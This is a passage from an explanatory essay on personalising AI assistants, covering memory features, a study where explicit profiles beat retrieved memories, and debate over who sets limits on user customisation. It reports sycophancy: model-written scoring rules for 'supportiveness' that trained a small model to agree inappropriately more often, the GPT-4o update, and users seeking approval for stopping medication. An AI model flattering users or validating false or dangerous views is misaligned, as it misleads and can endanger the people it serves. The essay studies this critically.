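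Memory lets assistants personalise answers without users having to state their preferences. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can carry information from one conversation to the next. Jain and colleagues note that Gemini can also draw on a person's web searches, and Meta's AI app on activity from Facebook and Instagram. Google's documentation for its business version of Gemini, updated in April 2026, describes user profiles, saved memories, connected data sources and controls for administrators. The more a system infers from such records, the more important it is that users can inspect and correct those inferences.

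In *PersonaFeedback*, LLMs given an explicit profile chose the suitable answer much more often than those given retrieved memories, which did no better than LLMs given no information. This supports asking users directly, although the raters also used the profiles to decide which answers were suitable.

A stated preference about tone can still affect substance. In another experiment from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote scoring rules for various desirable qualities. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but its rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" users' views. A small LLM trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on rules for the opposite quality.

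The average difference over 20 such qualities was 3 points, but the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce a difference. With randomly chosen qualities, the effect went in both directions. The effect also came from training, not from a setting that a user can switch on, so it is only indirect evidence about tone settings. It still suggests that developers should test whether a "supportive" personality corrects false claims as often as a neutral one.

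### Who sets the limits

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2024 that users should be free to personalise an LLM within limits set by governments and companies. Neither companies nor users could switch off the government's limits. A user could ask for a sarcastic chatbot, for example, but not for help with a crime. The limits could also cover choices that bind other people, and a shared safety check could guard against the drop in safety test scores seen after training on narrow preferences.

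The main objection is that this establishes who may overrule whom, but not what the limits should be. The people who choose the limits may have interests or values that users don't share. Laws differ between countries, and companies benefit when users enjoy a product. OpenAI's principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so having a rule was not enough. The company has said it is exploring ways to give the public a say in ChatGPT's default behaviour, which would involve more people in the choice but not remove the need to make it.

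The choice can be difficult when users ask for flattery. Refusing an adult's request that ChatGPT never criticise their poems seems paternalistic, but complying could be dangerous if the same person asks it to approve of their decision to stop taking prescribed medication. A limit that allows the first request and forbids the second has to depend on what is at stake, and the user's own ratings may be least reliable when the stakes are high. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreeable answers was twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low.
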